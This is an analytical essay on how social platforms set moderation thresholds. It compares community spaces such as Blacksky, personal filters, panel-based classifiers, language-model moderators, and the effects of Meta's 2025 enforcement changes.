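Blacksky began as a feed, a stream of posts by Black users, and now has its own app, servers and moderators. Its guidelines (Blacksky, 2025) reserve posting there for Black people but don't require a photograph. Moderators assume good faith, but permanently ban anyone they find pretending to be Black, with no appeal.

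People elsewhere on the network can also use Blacksky's moderation. Its moderators attach labels to posts, such as "misogynoir", meaning racism and sexism aimed at Black women. Anyone who subscribes to the labels can hide the labelled posts, see a warning first or ignore the label. According to Blacksky's moderation guide, a label can't delete a post from the network. Someone who thinks a label is wrong can still read the post, and people who never subscribed see no difference. Blacksky can also stop hostile accounts from viewing its feeds.

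Blacksky's guide has explicit rules for two kinds of comment that commercial classifiers often flag. It doesn't count a Black user's reclaimed slur among friends as harassment, and it doesn't penalise people who quote a slur to condemn it. But Blacksky's feed automatically drops any post that Bluesky's AI-based system has labelled. If that system labelled a post for using a reclaimed slur among friends, the post would disappear from the feed even though Blacksky's rule allows it.

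By August 2026, Blacksky had added posts that only its community can see, as Rando (2026) explains in *Blacksky Isn't Just Another Bluesky. Here's the Difference*. Blacksky therefore combines a closed space for some posts, a feed with restricted membership, and labels that anyone can use.

Blacksky's size depends on who is counted. The Berkman Klein Center's *Why Bluesky Is Letting Users Write Their Own Social Media Rules* (2025) put the feed at well over a quarter of a million users in May 2025. Rando claims more than 3 million "community members" in August 2026 without defining the term. Anyone with a Bluesky account can log in to Blacksky's app, so the larger figure may include many people who only read, and many who aren't Black. Inferring that the community grew twelvefold in 15 months would be risky.

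Applying a separate moderation standard on a shared network proved difficult. In October 2025, during a dispute over a user ban, Sheffield pointed out that Blacksky still relied on Bluesky's application server, the software that assembles what users see, and therefore depended on Bluesky's moderation decisions. Fraser later built a separate server, which Blacksky says made it possible to "un-ban" a user called Link. He built it with AI coding tools, which also became controversial. Blacksky defended the tools as the only way for two developers to do the work without venture capital or advertising, and decided to ask its supporters whether they wanted the community to grow at all.

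Community-only posts raised another problem, because Bluesky's moderators can't see them. *Moderation on Blacksky-Only Posts*, a staff member's proposal to members, signed "marisa", offered a choice between automated moderation, volunteer "peer moderators" and a mixture of the two. For the automated option, the team would run a classifier on a month's uploads, about 100,000 photos and videos, and adjust its threshold after each of two trials. The members chose the mixture.

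The proposal's automated option would come with regular reports on how often human moderators reverse the software's labels. Those reports would show wrongful labels, but not how much offensive material the software had missed. To measure that, Blacksky would have to check a sample of unlabelled images.

### The case for separate spaces

Separate spaces can avoid errors that no single policy can. If two communities disagree about some comments and each has its own forum, one forum can remove those comments and the other can keep them, so neither community has cause to complain about its own space. Dwork and colleagues prove that when people won't tolerate any content they dislike, a well-chosen window can retain the largest compatible community.

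A separate space also protects its members without imposing their norm on everyone else. A person whose comment was removed from r/lgbt could post it in r/ainbow, so the removal restricted them less than one across all of Reddit would have. Blacksky's labels restrict outsiders even less, because the post stays up.

Moderators from the community should also find it easier to recognise in-group speech. Fraser, Blacksky's founder, told HYFIN (2024) that its "context-aware, Black moderators" could respond faster than Bluesky's team, which had to handle everyone else's reports. This is Fraser's own assessment, but it is plausible.

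Lauwerends (2026), in *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety*, adds that Black people shouldn't have to wait for large platforms to improve. In September 2026 Blacksky introduced a label for "digital blackface", such as using images of Black people to portray them as loud or violent. Members vote on new labels, so they can turn a complaint into a rule without persuading a company that mostly serves other people. Lauwerends also says that Black people get suspended more often for discussing discrimination, but the research cited didn't measure suspensions. It found that algorithms and users on a neighbourhood network flagged descriptions of racism.

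### Objections and replies

If people who object to racist comments move to their own space, the main platform may face less pressure to deal with those comments. Racist posts that Blacksky labels stay in place for Black users who haven't subscribed to the labels. Several people, including the Black respondent who spoke of segregation, also object to excluding anyone by race, whatever the purpose.

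Defenders can reply that these spaces are only partly separate. Unverified users can read every thread on r/BlackPeopleTwitter and comment on most of them, and most Blacksky posts still travel across the wider network. Separation is also common on Bluesky outside safe spaces. Sokoto, Badhuf and colleagues (2026) studied the network's user-made blocklists in *Open or Blocked Skies?*, and Queen Mary University of London reports that community blocking affects the visibility of more than 90% of Bluesky's content. Being on a blocklist had little effect on people's later activity, so this sort of exclusion doesn't seem to silence them. But a blocked person can still post to everyone else, whereas an unverified member of r/BlackPeopleTwitter can't comment in a restricted thread.

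**Policing of dissenting members.** A space with one norm has to suppress some of its own members' views. Blacksky's guidelines forbid "Diaspora Wars", meaning talk that sets Black communities against one another. One of its labels covers both white supremacy and "internalized anti-blackness". The guide's example is harmful generalisations based on respectability politics, the idea that Black people should win acceptance by behaving in ways the majority approves of. A Black member who defended that idea could receive the same label as a white supremacist.

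Blacksky responds that its members chose the rules and can appeal most decisions to a different moderator. Input from 645 people shaped the guidelines. That is far more consultation than most platforms attempt, but those people were fewer than one in 380 of the feed's users at the time, and they were probably more committed than the rest.

r/BlackPeopleTwitter shows how a minority can have minorities of its own. Ten survey respondents described discrimination or poor representation within the forum. A Black woman wrote that it "isn't a safe place for black women", and another Black respondent felt that African Americans were pitted against other Black people. Blacksky's misogynoir label addresses the first complaint directly, and its ban on diaspora wars may help with the second. Each new rule protects some members by restricting others, though, so the choice between wrongful removals and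 missed offence comes up again inside the safe space.

Checking photographs adds to the work of the volunteers who moderate r/BlackPeopleTwitter. One white applicant reported asking three times to join, hearing nothing, and then receiving a permanent ban. Blacksky warned in its proposal that its moderators already reviewed a great deal of harassment every day and that this took a toll on them. Its volunteer option included 10 to 15 peer moderators. Even with 15, looking at all 100,000 images a month would mean about 6,700 each, or more than 200 a day.

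Blacksky is also short of money. Open Collective's *Blacksky Algorithms* page lists contributions of about $6,158 a month, or roughly a fifth of a cent for each of the 3 million members that Rando claims. Blacksky says this pays for infrastructure but not for the salaries of the project's five full-time workers.

The usual reply is that somebody has to see the abuse, and without moderators the members would. Software can take over part of the work, as Blacksky's members agreed it should. But the software needs a threshold, and its mistakes will fall on the people the space exists to protect.

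Separate spaces may reduce contact between groups, leaving outsiders with fewer chances to learn from a minority and members with fewer chances to change anyone's mind. Fortune reported in 2025 that the investor Mark Cuban had made a similar complaint about Bluesky as a whole, telling its users that a "lack of diversity of thought" was hurting the network. He was talking mainly about politics, and his opinion of Bluesky isn't evidence about Blacksky.

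The restrictions on r/BlackPeopleTwitter haven't ended contact between groups. Of the 250 survey respondents, 155 said they visited partly for news or for Black people's views on current events, and white respondents described learning from threads in which they rarely or never commented. But reading without being able to reply is a limited kind of contact, and outsiders can't even read community-only posts on Blacksky. We also can't tell from either case how much the groups would have talked to each other in an open forum, or how much of that conversation would have been friendly.

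### What members' satisfaction can't tell a platform

People choose these spaces, so the members who stay are the ones most likely to approve of the rules. Suppose 1,000 Black users try a forum with restricted threads, and 700 leave because they find verification intrusive or prefer an open argument. In a survey, 90% of the remaining 300 might say they approve, but those 270 people are only 27% of everyone who tried the forum. If a platform applied the same rule everywhere, the 700 who left the forum would have to accept it or leave the platform.

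Similarly, r/ainbow members' preference for light moderation doesn't mean that LGBT people across Reddit would be happy with it, particularly if they had no r/lgbt to go to. Gibson's comparison of people who used both forums reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because those people still chose which conversations to have in which forum.

Comparing restricted threads with open ones wouldn't settle the matter either, because moderators restrict threads that are already going badly. They could get better evidence by choosing at random which borderline threads to restrict, much as Matias did when he posted the rules in r/science, and then counting how many Black members comment and how many return. That would measure how a restriction affects people who had already chosen the forum. To predict the effect of a platform-wide rule, researchers would also need to study people who had tried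 the forum and left, and people who had never wanted to join.

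## User studies and prototypes: letting communities or readers set the threshold

Separate forums suit people who are willing to move. A platform can also keep its members in one place and treat a comment differently depending on where it appears or who is reading it. Designers have tried four main ways to do this: a threshold for each community, a filter for each reader, a classifier that predicts how a chosen panel would judge a comment, and a language model that applies a community's written rules.

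### A threshold for each community

Twitch streamers can adjust AutoMod for their own channels. Shukla and colleagues explain that a streamer can set the filters for profanity and discriminatory content separately, each on a five-point scale, and can add a list of banned words. A streamer whose viewers are comfortable with swearing can turn down the profanity filter and leave the others unchanged. Viewers can also turn on coarser filters of their own, but these can't restore a message that AutoMod has withheld.

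Streamers can set AutoMod strictly to reduce missed offences or loosely to reduce wrongful removals. Only viewers who share the streamer's norm benefit. No setting catches much implicit hate, because AutoMod relies so heavily on slurs.

Volunteer moderators on Reddit set up bots that automatically remove comments, for example because they contain certain words. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied how often moderators reverse such decisions in *The Gray Area*. They used public logs of 4.3 million decisions over five years from 24 communities, many of them political or controversial. They counted a case as disputed if two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same comment.

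Alipour and colleagues report that one case in seven was disputed, but this figure is the share of actions (13.5%). The share of comments that were disputed must be smaller, since every disputed comment involves at least two actions. The logs cover about 3.7 million comments, so at most 8% of them were disputed.

In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision. In nearly all of those, the bot removed a comment and a human then restored it. These removals were wrongful by the standards of the community's own moderators, even though the community had chosen the bot.

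Humans both started and ended 8% of the disputes, or fewer than one comment in 100. Moderators may seldom check each other's decisions, so this low rate doesn't show that they usually agree. When one moderator overruled another, the one overruling had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. The logs don't cover ordinary members who disagreed with all of the moderators, so they capture only part of the conflict that remains when a community sets the threshold.

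### A filter for each reader

With a personal filter, the platform scores each comment once and compares the score with a threshold the reader has chosen. If the score is higher, the platform hides the comment from that reader, blurs it or puts a warning in front of it. Everyone else can still see it.

Letting readers set their own threshold reduces missed offence for those who want strict moderation, without deleting anything that other readers find acceptable. In the invented community where 60% of members accept a reclaimed slur and 40% object to it, each member could in principle get the verdict they want. The comment stays up but its author loses part of the audience, a milder version of what shadowbanned creators complained about. Dwork and colleagues proved that personalised feeds can also shrink a community in some circumstances.

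A personal filter doesn't stop other people from seeing abuse and acting on it. If someone posts a woman's home address, she can hide the post from herself, but strangers can still turn up at her door. Hiding it may even put her in more danger. For *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023), Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues interviewed a comedian who had received rape threats and wanted to keep seeing threatening posts because they might warn her of violence offline.

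She was one of 24 social media users who tried four kinds of filter on a simulated feed of tweets. Two of the others had already stopped using Twitter because of harmful content, so better filters might have kept some people like them. But many interviewees didn't want strict settings, often because they were afraid of missing something important or wanted to hear other people out.

For *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, Jhaver and Zhang (2023) surveyed 984 US adults on that choice, beginning in November 2022.

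| | Hate speech | Violent content | Sexually explicit content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support removal by the platform for everyone | 72.8% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| Support personal settings | 69.9% | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| Prefer personal settings if they can have only one | 52.4% | 52.0% | 55.3% |

Most people wanted both. When they had to choose, slightly more chose personal settings, but the margin of error was about three points, so the result for hate speech is close to an even split. Some of those who chose personal settings may have wanted no moderation at all, since the settings included that option.

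Strong supporters of free speech had 2.7 times the odds of preferring personal settings for hate speech. People who thought hate speech had a powerful effect on others tended to prefer removal by the platform. White respondents and everyone else did not differ clearly in their preferences, but the analysis didn't include sexuality or whether someone had been a target of hate.

In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech. The survey had three rounds, and after each of the first two, the researchers dropped the options that fewer than half of the participants rated as important. The activists most wanted filters for conversations, such as comment sections, and for feeds chosen by an algorithm. They also wanted to be able to check what a filter had done and reverse it, which would let them recover comments it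 had wrongly hidden. The activists didn't use a filter during the study, so it doesn't show whether one would keep them on Instagram.

### How well a personal threshold works

In 2021, Kumar and colleagues also used their toxicity ratings to test personal thresholds. When they applied the same threshold to Perspective scores for everyone, 37% of the decisions matched what participants said they wanted to see. With a separate threshold for each person, the average rose to 68%, and results improved for 71.5% of participants.

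This improvement is much less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose their thresholds to maximise F1, a measure that combines precision and recall but doesn't count comments correctly left up. Their common threshold therefore flagged most of the comments, and only 35% of its flags were right. A filter that hid nothing would have avoided the 65% of flags that were wrong but missed the 35% that were right. It would have been right roughly 57–64% of the time, depending on where in the researchers' range the common threshold lay, which is not far below the 68% for personal thresholds.

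Even the 68% may be too high. Each person rated only 20 comments, and the researchers appear to have tested each threshold on the same comments they used to choose it. Anyone who wanted to hide nothing got a threshold of 1, which was bound to match their wishes.

For 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was 0, which hides everything. Perspective's scores were evidently poor at separating the comments these people disliked from the rest, so a slider based on those scores would be almost useless to them.

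Thresholds for demographic groups helped less than personal ones. Setting thresholds by age raised accuracy by up to 20.6%, but setting them by LGBTQ+ identity brought no improvement, and setting them by race made the results slightly worse. These comparisons use the same weak baseline, but they fit the finding that people within a group often disagree about offence.

In the earlier example, coded insults score lower than gay users' jokes, so any personal threshold that hides the insults also hides the jokes. To hide only the insults, the platform needs scores based on a different set of judgments.

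### Predicting the verdict of a chosen panel

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a classifier that can produce such scores without a new round of labelling. They trained it on the ratings from Kumar and colleagues, which came with information about each rater. The classifier works as follows:

1. A developer or moderator describes who should fill the 12 seats on a jury, for example four LGBTQ+ people, four Black women and four people of any background.
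2. The program picks raters from the dataset who fit these descriptions.
3. For each of them, it predicts how toxic they would find the new comment on a scale from 0 to 4. The prediction draws on the text, the groups the person belongs to and the person's own past ratings.
4. It averages the 12 predictions, repeats the process with 100 juries of the same make-up, and takes the middle result. An average of 1 or more counts as toxic.

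Replacing one juror can change the outcome. Suppose eight jurors would rate a comment at 0.5 and four at 1.8. The average is 0.93, so the comment counts as acceptable. If one of the eight is replaced by someone who would rate it at 1.8, the average rises to 1.04 and the comment counts as toxic.

The program's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. The improvement was especially large for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. When the program used only the groups a rater belonged to, the overall error was 0.81, so most of the improvement came from the rater's own past ratings.

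A jury can reduce either error, depending on who sits on it. Black jurors who accept a comment that most raters would reject can prevent a wrongful removal, and jurors who recognise a coded insult can prevent a missed offence. Both decisions are improvements by the jurors' standards, but other readers may see them as new mistakes.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. Non-white jurors' share of these juries was 2.9 times their share of the original dataset, and non-binary jurors' share was 31.5 times as large. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37.2% of the time on the rest.

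The moderators' choices probably don't account for the whole 13.6%. Gordon and colleagues compared their own program, using the chosen juries, to a different program. Theirs also predicted average ratings more accurately when the raters were not specially chosen, so some verdicts would have changed whoever was on the jury. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the moderators' choices by comparing the chosen juries with juries that matched the original dataset. They also don't say how many verdicts changed from toxic to acceptable and how many changed the other way, so we can't tell which error the juries mainly reduced.

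### Giving a language model written rules

Jury learning needs ratings from thousands of people. A general-purpose language model can instead apply a policy written in ordinary language to each comment, and a community can change the policy by editing a sentence. The instructions in the test set *GMP* (2026), for example, list permitted and forbidden kinds of content and tell the model to treat everything else as safe.

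A community could permit members to use reclaimed slurs with one another and forbid stereotypes that contain no slurs. If the model applied both rules correctly, it would make fewer wrongful removals and miss less offence, as judged by people who agree with the policy. It would still need to know who was speaking to apply the first rule.

Written rules often omit the criteria moderators actually use. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tested classifiers on 100 items from each of 97 Reddit communities. Models that were told which community an item came from did better than models that weren't. But ChatGPT did no better with a community's name and official rules than with the name alone, and the study found that moderators' criteria for the more specific rules often couldn't be inferred from the text. Newer models may apply written rules more carefully, but they would still lack the unwritten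 criteria. A guide as explicit as Blacksky's, which covers reclaimed and quoted slurs, would give a model more information.

A clear policy can still be hard to apply when its rules interact. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) turned platforms' public policies into 93 rules and tested models on 2,166 cases that combined images and text. The models could often spot some of the relevant evidence, but they had trouble working out how rules affected one another, whether they had enough information to decide, and how to change a decision when they received missing context. A model would need to do all three to apply an exception for reclaimed slurs.

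Alipour and colleagues compared language models' verdicts with moderators' final decisions in 24,000 cases from the Reddit logs, half of them disputed. The models matched moderators less well on the disputed cases. Their agreement was more consistent for removals than for approvals, so a community that let such a model settle its disputes might see many wrongful removals.

Some researchers give the model similar past decisions to imitate instead of written rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests this approach among others. Past decisions can convey criteria that nobody wrote down, but they also contain the moderators' mistakes. If a community's moderators had always ignored some of its members, the model would learn to do the same.

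### Sending disputed comments to people

If models handle disputed comments poorly, a platform could try to identify those comments and have people decide them. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposes a method for this. A program has one language model judge each comment five times, each time with instructions to focus on a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each of these five "agents" votes to keep or remove the comment and writes a justification. The program then measures how similar the justifications are.

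Wawer and Chudziak expected comments to be most likely to divide people when the agents gave similar reasons but voted differently. If the agents all cite the same insult and the same political point, a split vote suggests that they weigh the two differently.

They tested this on a public collection of comments in which several people had rated each item for hate speech. They used 200 comments to train a rival program, 200 to choose cut-offs and 1,000 for the test. In the results below, the agents "agreed" if at least four of the five voted the same way.

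| Agents agreed | Similar justifications | Test items | Average disagreement among human raters (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | 197 | 0.34 |
| Yes | Yes | 41 | 0.59 |
| No | No | 635 | 0.73 |
| No | Yes | 127 | 0.81 |

Human raters disagreed most about the last group, as the theory predicted. The second row fits the theory less well. Its comments, on which the agents agreed for similar reasons, were supposed to be the safest to automate, but people disagreed about them more than about the comments in the first row. However, 41 items is a small sample.

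The task was to find the quarter of items that divided human raters most. The method's F1 was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for a simpler method that used only the justifications and 0.56 for the program trained on 200 labelled items. The trained program was slightly better at ranking items by how disputed they were. When all five agents had the same instructions, F1 fell to 0.50, so giving the agents different perspectives seems to help.

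F1 doesn't show how many items reviewers would have to check or how many disputed items they would miss. If the program sent them only the 127 items in the last row, an F1 of 0.59 would mean that about 111 of those items were among the 250 most disputed. Reviewers would waste little time, but about 139 of the most disputed items would never reach them. Sending every item on which the agents disagreed would catch more of them, but reviewers would have to check 76% of the test set.

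A live platform has far more bland comments than this test set, so the share needing review should be lower there. But Wawer and Chudziak haven't tried the method with working moderators. They also note that human raters may have disagreed because an item was unclear or lacked context, in which case a reviewer might need the rest of the conversation more than a different set of values.

Human review could reduce both wrongful removals and missed offence for a minority community if the reviewers knew what that community considers offensive. Otherwise, it would replace the model's guess with an outsider's. Reviewers would also never see a coded insult if all five agents overlooked it and voted to keep it.

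### Who does the work

Personal filters shift work from the platform to its users, and people who receive the most abuse have the most to do. Jhaver and colleagues interviewed several people who resented this. One said social media was "supposed to be fun" and that she didn't want to design a filter for free on her lunch break. Another felt uncomfortable typing a racist slur into a word filter to block it. Two argued that platforms should pay users for choosing settings, because those choices provide valuable training data.

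Shared tools can reduce the burden. Luther and colleagues describe FilterBuddy, which generates alternative spellings of a blocked word and lets users share their lists. On Blacksky, moderators label posts once for everyone who subscribes. For algorithmic feeds, the activists in Germany asked for highly automated filters that needed little setup.

Supporters of personal filters can fairly reply that users know things a platform doesn't, such as whether a friend is joking, and that many of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed were willing to put in some effort. The public is divided over who should take the lead in making social media safer. In an international survey that RealKM's *Brain power* (2025) describes, 35% of respondents said platforms, 31% said individual users and 30% said governments.

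### Settings that people leave alone

A filter that is off by default protects only the people who turn it on. One interviewee told Jhaver and colleagues that he would be too tired after work to customise anything. Others worried about children and people who are bad with technology. Newcomers may be the least likely to have found the settings, and on Wikipedia they were especially likely to leave after an insult.

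The number of people using filters also affects the threshold the platform should set for everyone else. In the earlier example, where each kind of error led to 0.01 expected exits, the platform's threshold was 0.5. If filters prevented 80% of the readers' exits, the platform could raise its threshold to about 0.83 and remove far fewer comments. If they prevented only 5%, the best threshold would be 0.51. If a platform relaxed its rules in the hope that people would use filters, but few did, it would miss a lot of offence that drives people away.

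The default is therefore itself a moderation policy. A strict one hides acceptable comments from people who never asked for a filter, and the people who wrote them may not know why nobody replies. If the default is lenient, new members are exposed to offensive comments until they find the settings. The platform could ask people to choose when they join, but it would have to explain the options well, because interviewees often couldn't tell what "toxicity" meant on a slider or how one level differed from the next.

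### Who sits on the panel

Panels require less work from readers, but somebody has to choose the members. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group, by accident or on purpose. The moderators in their study, 12 of whom were white, meant well but still chose on behalf of communities that had no say. Giving a minority a few seats may also change nothing if the other jurors consistently outvote it.

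Gordon and colleagues suggest varying the jury by topic so that, for instance, more women judge comments about women's issues. They also recommend publishing the make-up of each jury and letting anyone test how a different one would decide. Their program can find the smallest change in jury seats that would reverse a verdict, which would give people something specific to argue about.

Publication would not make the jury representative. The program can only imitate people who rated comments for the original dataset, all of whom lived in the United States. It dropped about 4% of the seats that moderators requested because the dataset had too few people with those combinations of identities. The jurors' opinions date from when they rated the comments, and the jurors never discuss a case or hear from the comment's author. A community could ask its own members for new ratings, but it would need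 enough of them to reflect its internal disagreements.

Gordon and colleagues also worry that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions, and argue that the company should remain accountable. Juries also make raters' privacy harder to protect. To put gay jurors on a panel, the developer has to record which raters are gay, and someone might identify them if the dataset leaked. The risk is greatest for raters with rare combinations of traits. Only 54 of the more than 11,000 raters in the program's test data were Hispanic, male and conservative.

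## A change for a whole platform: Meta since January 2025

Most people use platforms where one company sets the rules and thresholds for everyone. On 7 January 2025 the largest of those companies, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, chose to make fewer wrongful removals and accept more missed offence. Meta has published figures on both since then, so this is the closest thing to a full-scale test of a more permissive threshold. The results are harder to interpret because Meta changed several other things on the same day.

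### Two changes at once

Hendrix (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, transcribed the video in which Meta's chief executive explained the decision. Meta's filters had been scanning for every kind of violation. They would now scan only for illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after somebody reported them. The filters would also need "much higher confidence" before taking anything down.

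Zuckerberg called the change "a trade-off" in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer posts by innocent people. He said Meta was making it because the filters made too many mistakes and the recent US elections felt like a cultural turning point towards free speech. The rule proposed by Binns and colleagues would require a discussion of who had been leaving Meta's platforms and why, which he didn't give.

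The change could still have helped some minority users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation had caused mistakes. EFF (2025) cited news reports that some of those mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, and hoped Meta would apply the lighter restrictions for all users and not only on contentious US political topics.

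Waiting for reports has a different effect from raising a threshold, because somebody has to see an insult before reporting it. In Nextdoor's trials, hiding comments only after a report prevented far fewer views of offensive comments than filtering them immediately. An insult about gay people may also stay up indefinitely in a group where nobody objects to it.

Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct. According to the *Social Media Safety Index*, published by the LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, the rules now explicitly allow users to call LGBTQ people mentally ill or abnormal. Whether a filter missed such a post or the rules allow it makes no difference to a gay user who sees it, but it greatly changes Meta's statistics, as these invented numbers show.

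| Per million views | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insults that both sets of rules forbid | 120 | 150 |
| Insults that only the old rules forbid | 80 | 150 |
| Missed offence by the old rules | 200 | 300 |
| Missed offence by the rules in force | 200 | 150 |

Users who agree with the old rules see 50% more offensive content, while the company can truthfully report a 25% fall in violations.

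### Fewer mistakes and fewer removals

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first results of the change. The later figures below come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Period | Wrongful removals, by Meta's rules |
| --- | --- |
| December 2024 | One or two in every ten removals |
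| First quarter of 2025 | US number about half that of the previous quarter |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Weekly US number down by more than 75% since the effort began |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Less than 10% of removals on Facebook and 13% on Instagram, worldwide |
| First half of 2026 | About 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram, worldwide |

Some of these figures are numbers of mistakes and others are shares of removals, and the number can fall while the share stays the same. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a day and 15% of the removals are wrongful, which makes 150 mistakes. If it cuts removals to 500 a day and 15% are still wrongful, it makes half as many mistakes, 75, but is no better at telling acceptable posts from offensive ones.

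Much of Meta's improvement in 2025 probably came about this way. If the share of US removals that were wrongful fell from 15% to 10%, a 75% drop in mistakes would mean that removals fell by about 62%. That calculation is rough because it applies worldwide shares to the US, but other figures also point to far fewer removals. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest number since 2018. The looser rules must account for part of that drop.

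SMEX, a digital rights organisation, calls the decline in mistakes a by-product of looking for fewer violations. That seems mostly right, although Meta made the change to spare acceptable posts, and people whose posts stay up benefit whatever the reason. Better classifiers may also explain some of the improvement. Meta says it gave some classifiers additional signals, switched off systems that made too many mistakes, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

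To estimate precision, Meta has people relabel a sample of removed content using Meta's own rules. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may review an item, with a third to break ties. If Meta's labellers think that a sentence such as "Men are trash" breaks the rules, its removal counts as correct, even if the person who posted it disagrees.

The published shares also combine all kinds of violation. Overall precision could be 91% even if half the removals for hateful conduct were wrongful, provided that these made up 2% of all removals and 92% of the rest were correct. A gay user whose jokes keep being removed therefore can't tell from the 91% figure how often Meta misjudges posts like his.

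### What Meta's prevalence figures cover

Meta measures missed offence by prevalence. Earlier sections used that word for the share of comments that are offensive, but Meta uses it for the share of views that go to violating content, as Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explains. A hateful post that a million people see therefore counts for far more than one that ten people see. To estimate prevalence, the company samples content and has people label what shouldn't be there. Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric because it measures the violating content that moderation missed and people saw.

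Bullying and harassment made up 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook in late 2024 and 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, an increase of about 15% between the midpoints. Meta attributed the increase to a spike in March. The figure rose again in the third quarter, but Meta said this was largely due to new training and procedures for the people who label the samples. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that, according to a Meta spokesman, the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025.

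Meta attributed part of the increase in violent and graphic content to its efforts to reduce mistakes. The prevalence of this content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, and rose again in the second. By mid-2026 it was 0.20–0.21%, about three times the level before the change, though Meta attributes the latest rise to real-world events. This is the clearest sign in Meta's own figures of the trade-off that Zuckerberg described, but it concerns gore and violence rather than insults.

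A small change in an average can hide a large change for a minority. Suppose gay users account for 5% of views, and bullying makes up 0.2% of what they see and 0.06% of what everyone else sees. The average is 0.067%. If bullying then doubles for gay users and stays the same for everyone else, the average rises to 0.077%. These averages fit Facebook's ranges before and after the change, but a 15% increase for everyone would produce the same rise.

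Weighting by views also gives little importance to a reply that only its target reads. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says the bullying figure includes only cases that people can judge without a deeper understanding of context or meaning, so many coded insults don't count, however many people see them. Meta's claim that prevalence has barely changed refers to fairly obvious violations of its current rules, averaged over all its users.

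### What users and outside groups reported

*More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025) reports a 2025 survey of 7,032 users from 86 countries by the advocacy organisations UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out. Of the respondents, 72% said that harmful content aimed at protected groups had increased since January, and 26% said they had been a target of harmful content. Among LGBTQ respondents, 75% reported an increase.

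The organisations recruited people through their own mailing lists and social media accounts to reach the groups most at risk, and they state that the results don't apply to all Meta users. Someone on the mailing list of an organisation that campaigns against Meta's changes is more likely than most people to have noticed hateful posts and to want to say so. The survey also relied on memory, since nobody had asked the same people in 2024. For these reasons, it can't measure how much hateful content increased.

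The survey is more useful as evidence that some minority users felt less free to speak after a change meant to allow more speech. About 77% of respondents felt less safe expressing themselves. One told GLAAD that they were sometimes afraid to comment because of the violence in other people's replies. Others still complained about too much moderation, including one who said Instagram had threatened to suspend their account after they posted feminist and pro-Palestinian content and support for queer people.

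The survey did not measure how many users had left, and could hardly have done so, because it was for active users. A transgender user who had deleted her account in February, for example, would not have been eligible. Meta's reports also do not include the number of minority users who left or stopped posting.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress. According to ASIS International (2026), abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before the change to 78,000 in the six months after. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000.

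Those are very large increases, but they are counts of comments, not rates. The second period began just as Donald Trump returned to the presidency, when people may have written to politicians more. If the total number of comments doubled, the abusive share would have risen by about 60% instead of tripling. Members of Congress are also unusual targets, and abuse of them could surge without much changing the prevalence of abuse across Facebook.

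*The Data Makes it Undeniable*, an opinion piece in the Jewish Exponent, cites figures from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism. Antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of Jewish members of Congress averaged 6.5 a day before the change and 29.9 a day after 4 February 2025. The article also accuses Facebook of removing the accounts of people who document antisemitism and Jewish history. If both complaints are justified, Jewish users faced missed offence and wrongful removals at the same time, and moving a single threshold would not have fixed both.

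Early in 2026 the ADL tested the reporting system Meta had decided to rely on. Its researchers reported 253 Instagram accounts and posts they judged hateful or extremist, and Instagram removed 7%, according to Israel National News. Without a similar test from 2024, we can't say whether this was worse than before. But if users learn that reporting rarely leads to removal, they may stop doing it, and a system that depends on reports will then miss more offensive content.

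Social Media Today notes that reports of hate speech on Facebook in the EU fell by about 19% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and reports of bullying by about 30%. The fall is hard to interpret because people may have seen fewer insults, given up on reporting them, or left Facebook.

### Newer AI systems

In March 2026 Meta announced a second big change. Over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems for moderation wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods, and rely less on outside companies that supply human reviewers (Meta, 2026). People would still make the most complex and consequential decisions. Because the rules would stay the same, this change is in principle easier to interpret than the one in 2025.

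The early results in the announcement were impressive, but none concerned bullying or hateful conduct, where people disagree much more about what should be removed. In one test, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The other examples concerned scams, impersonation and stolen accounts.

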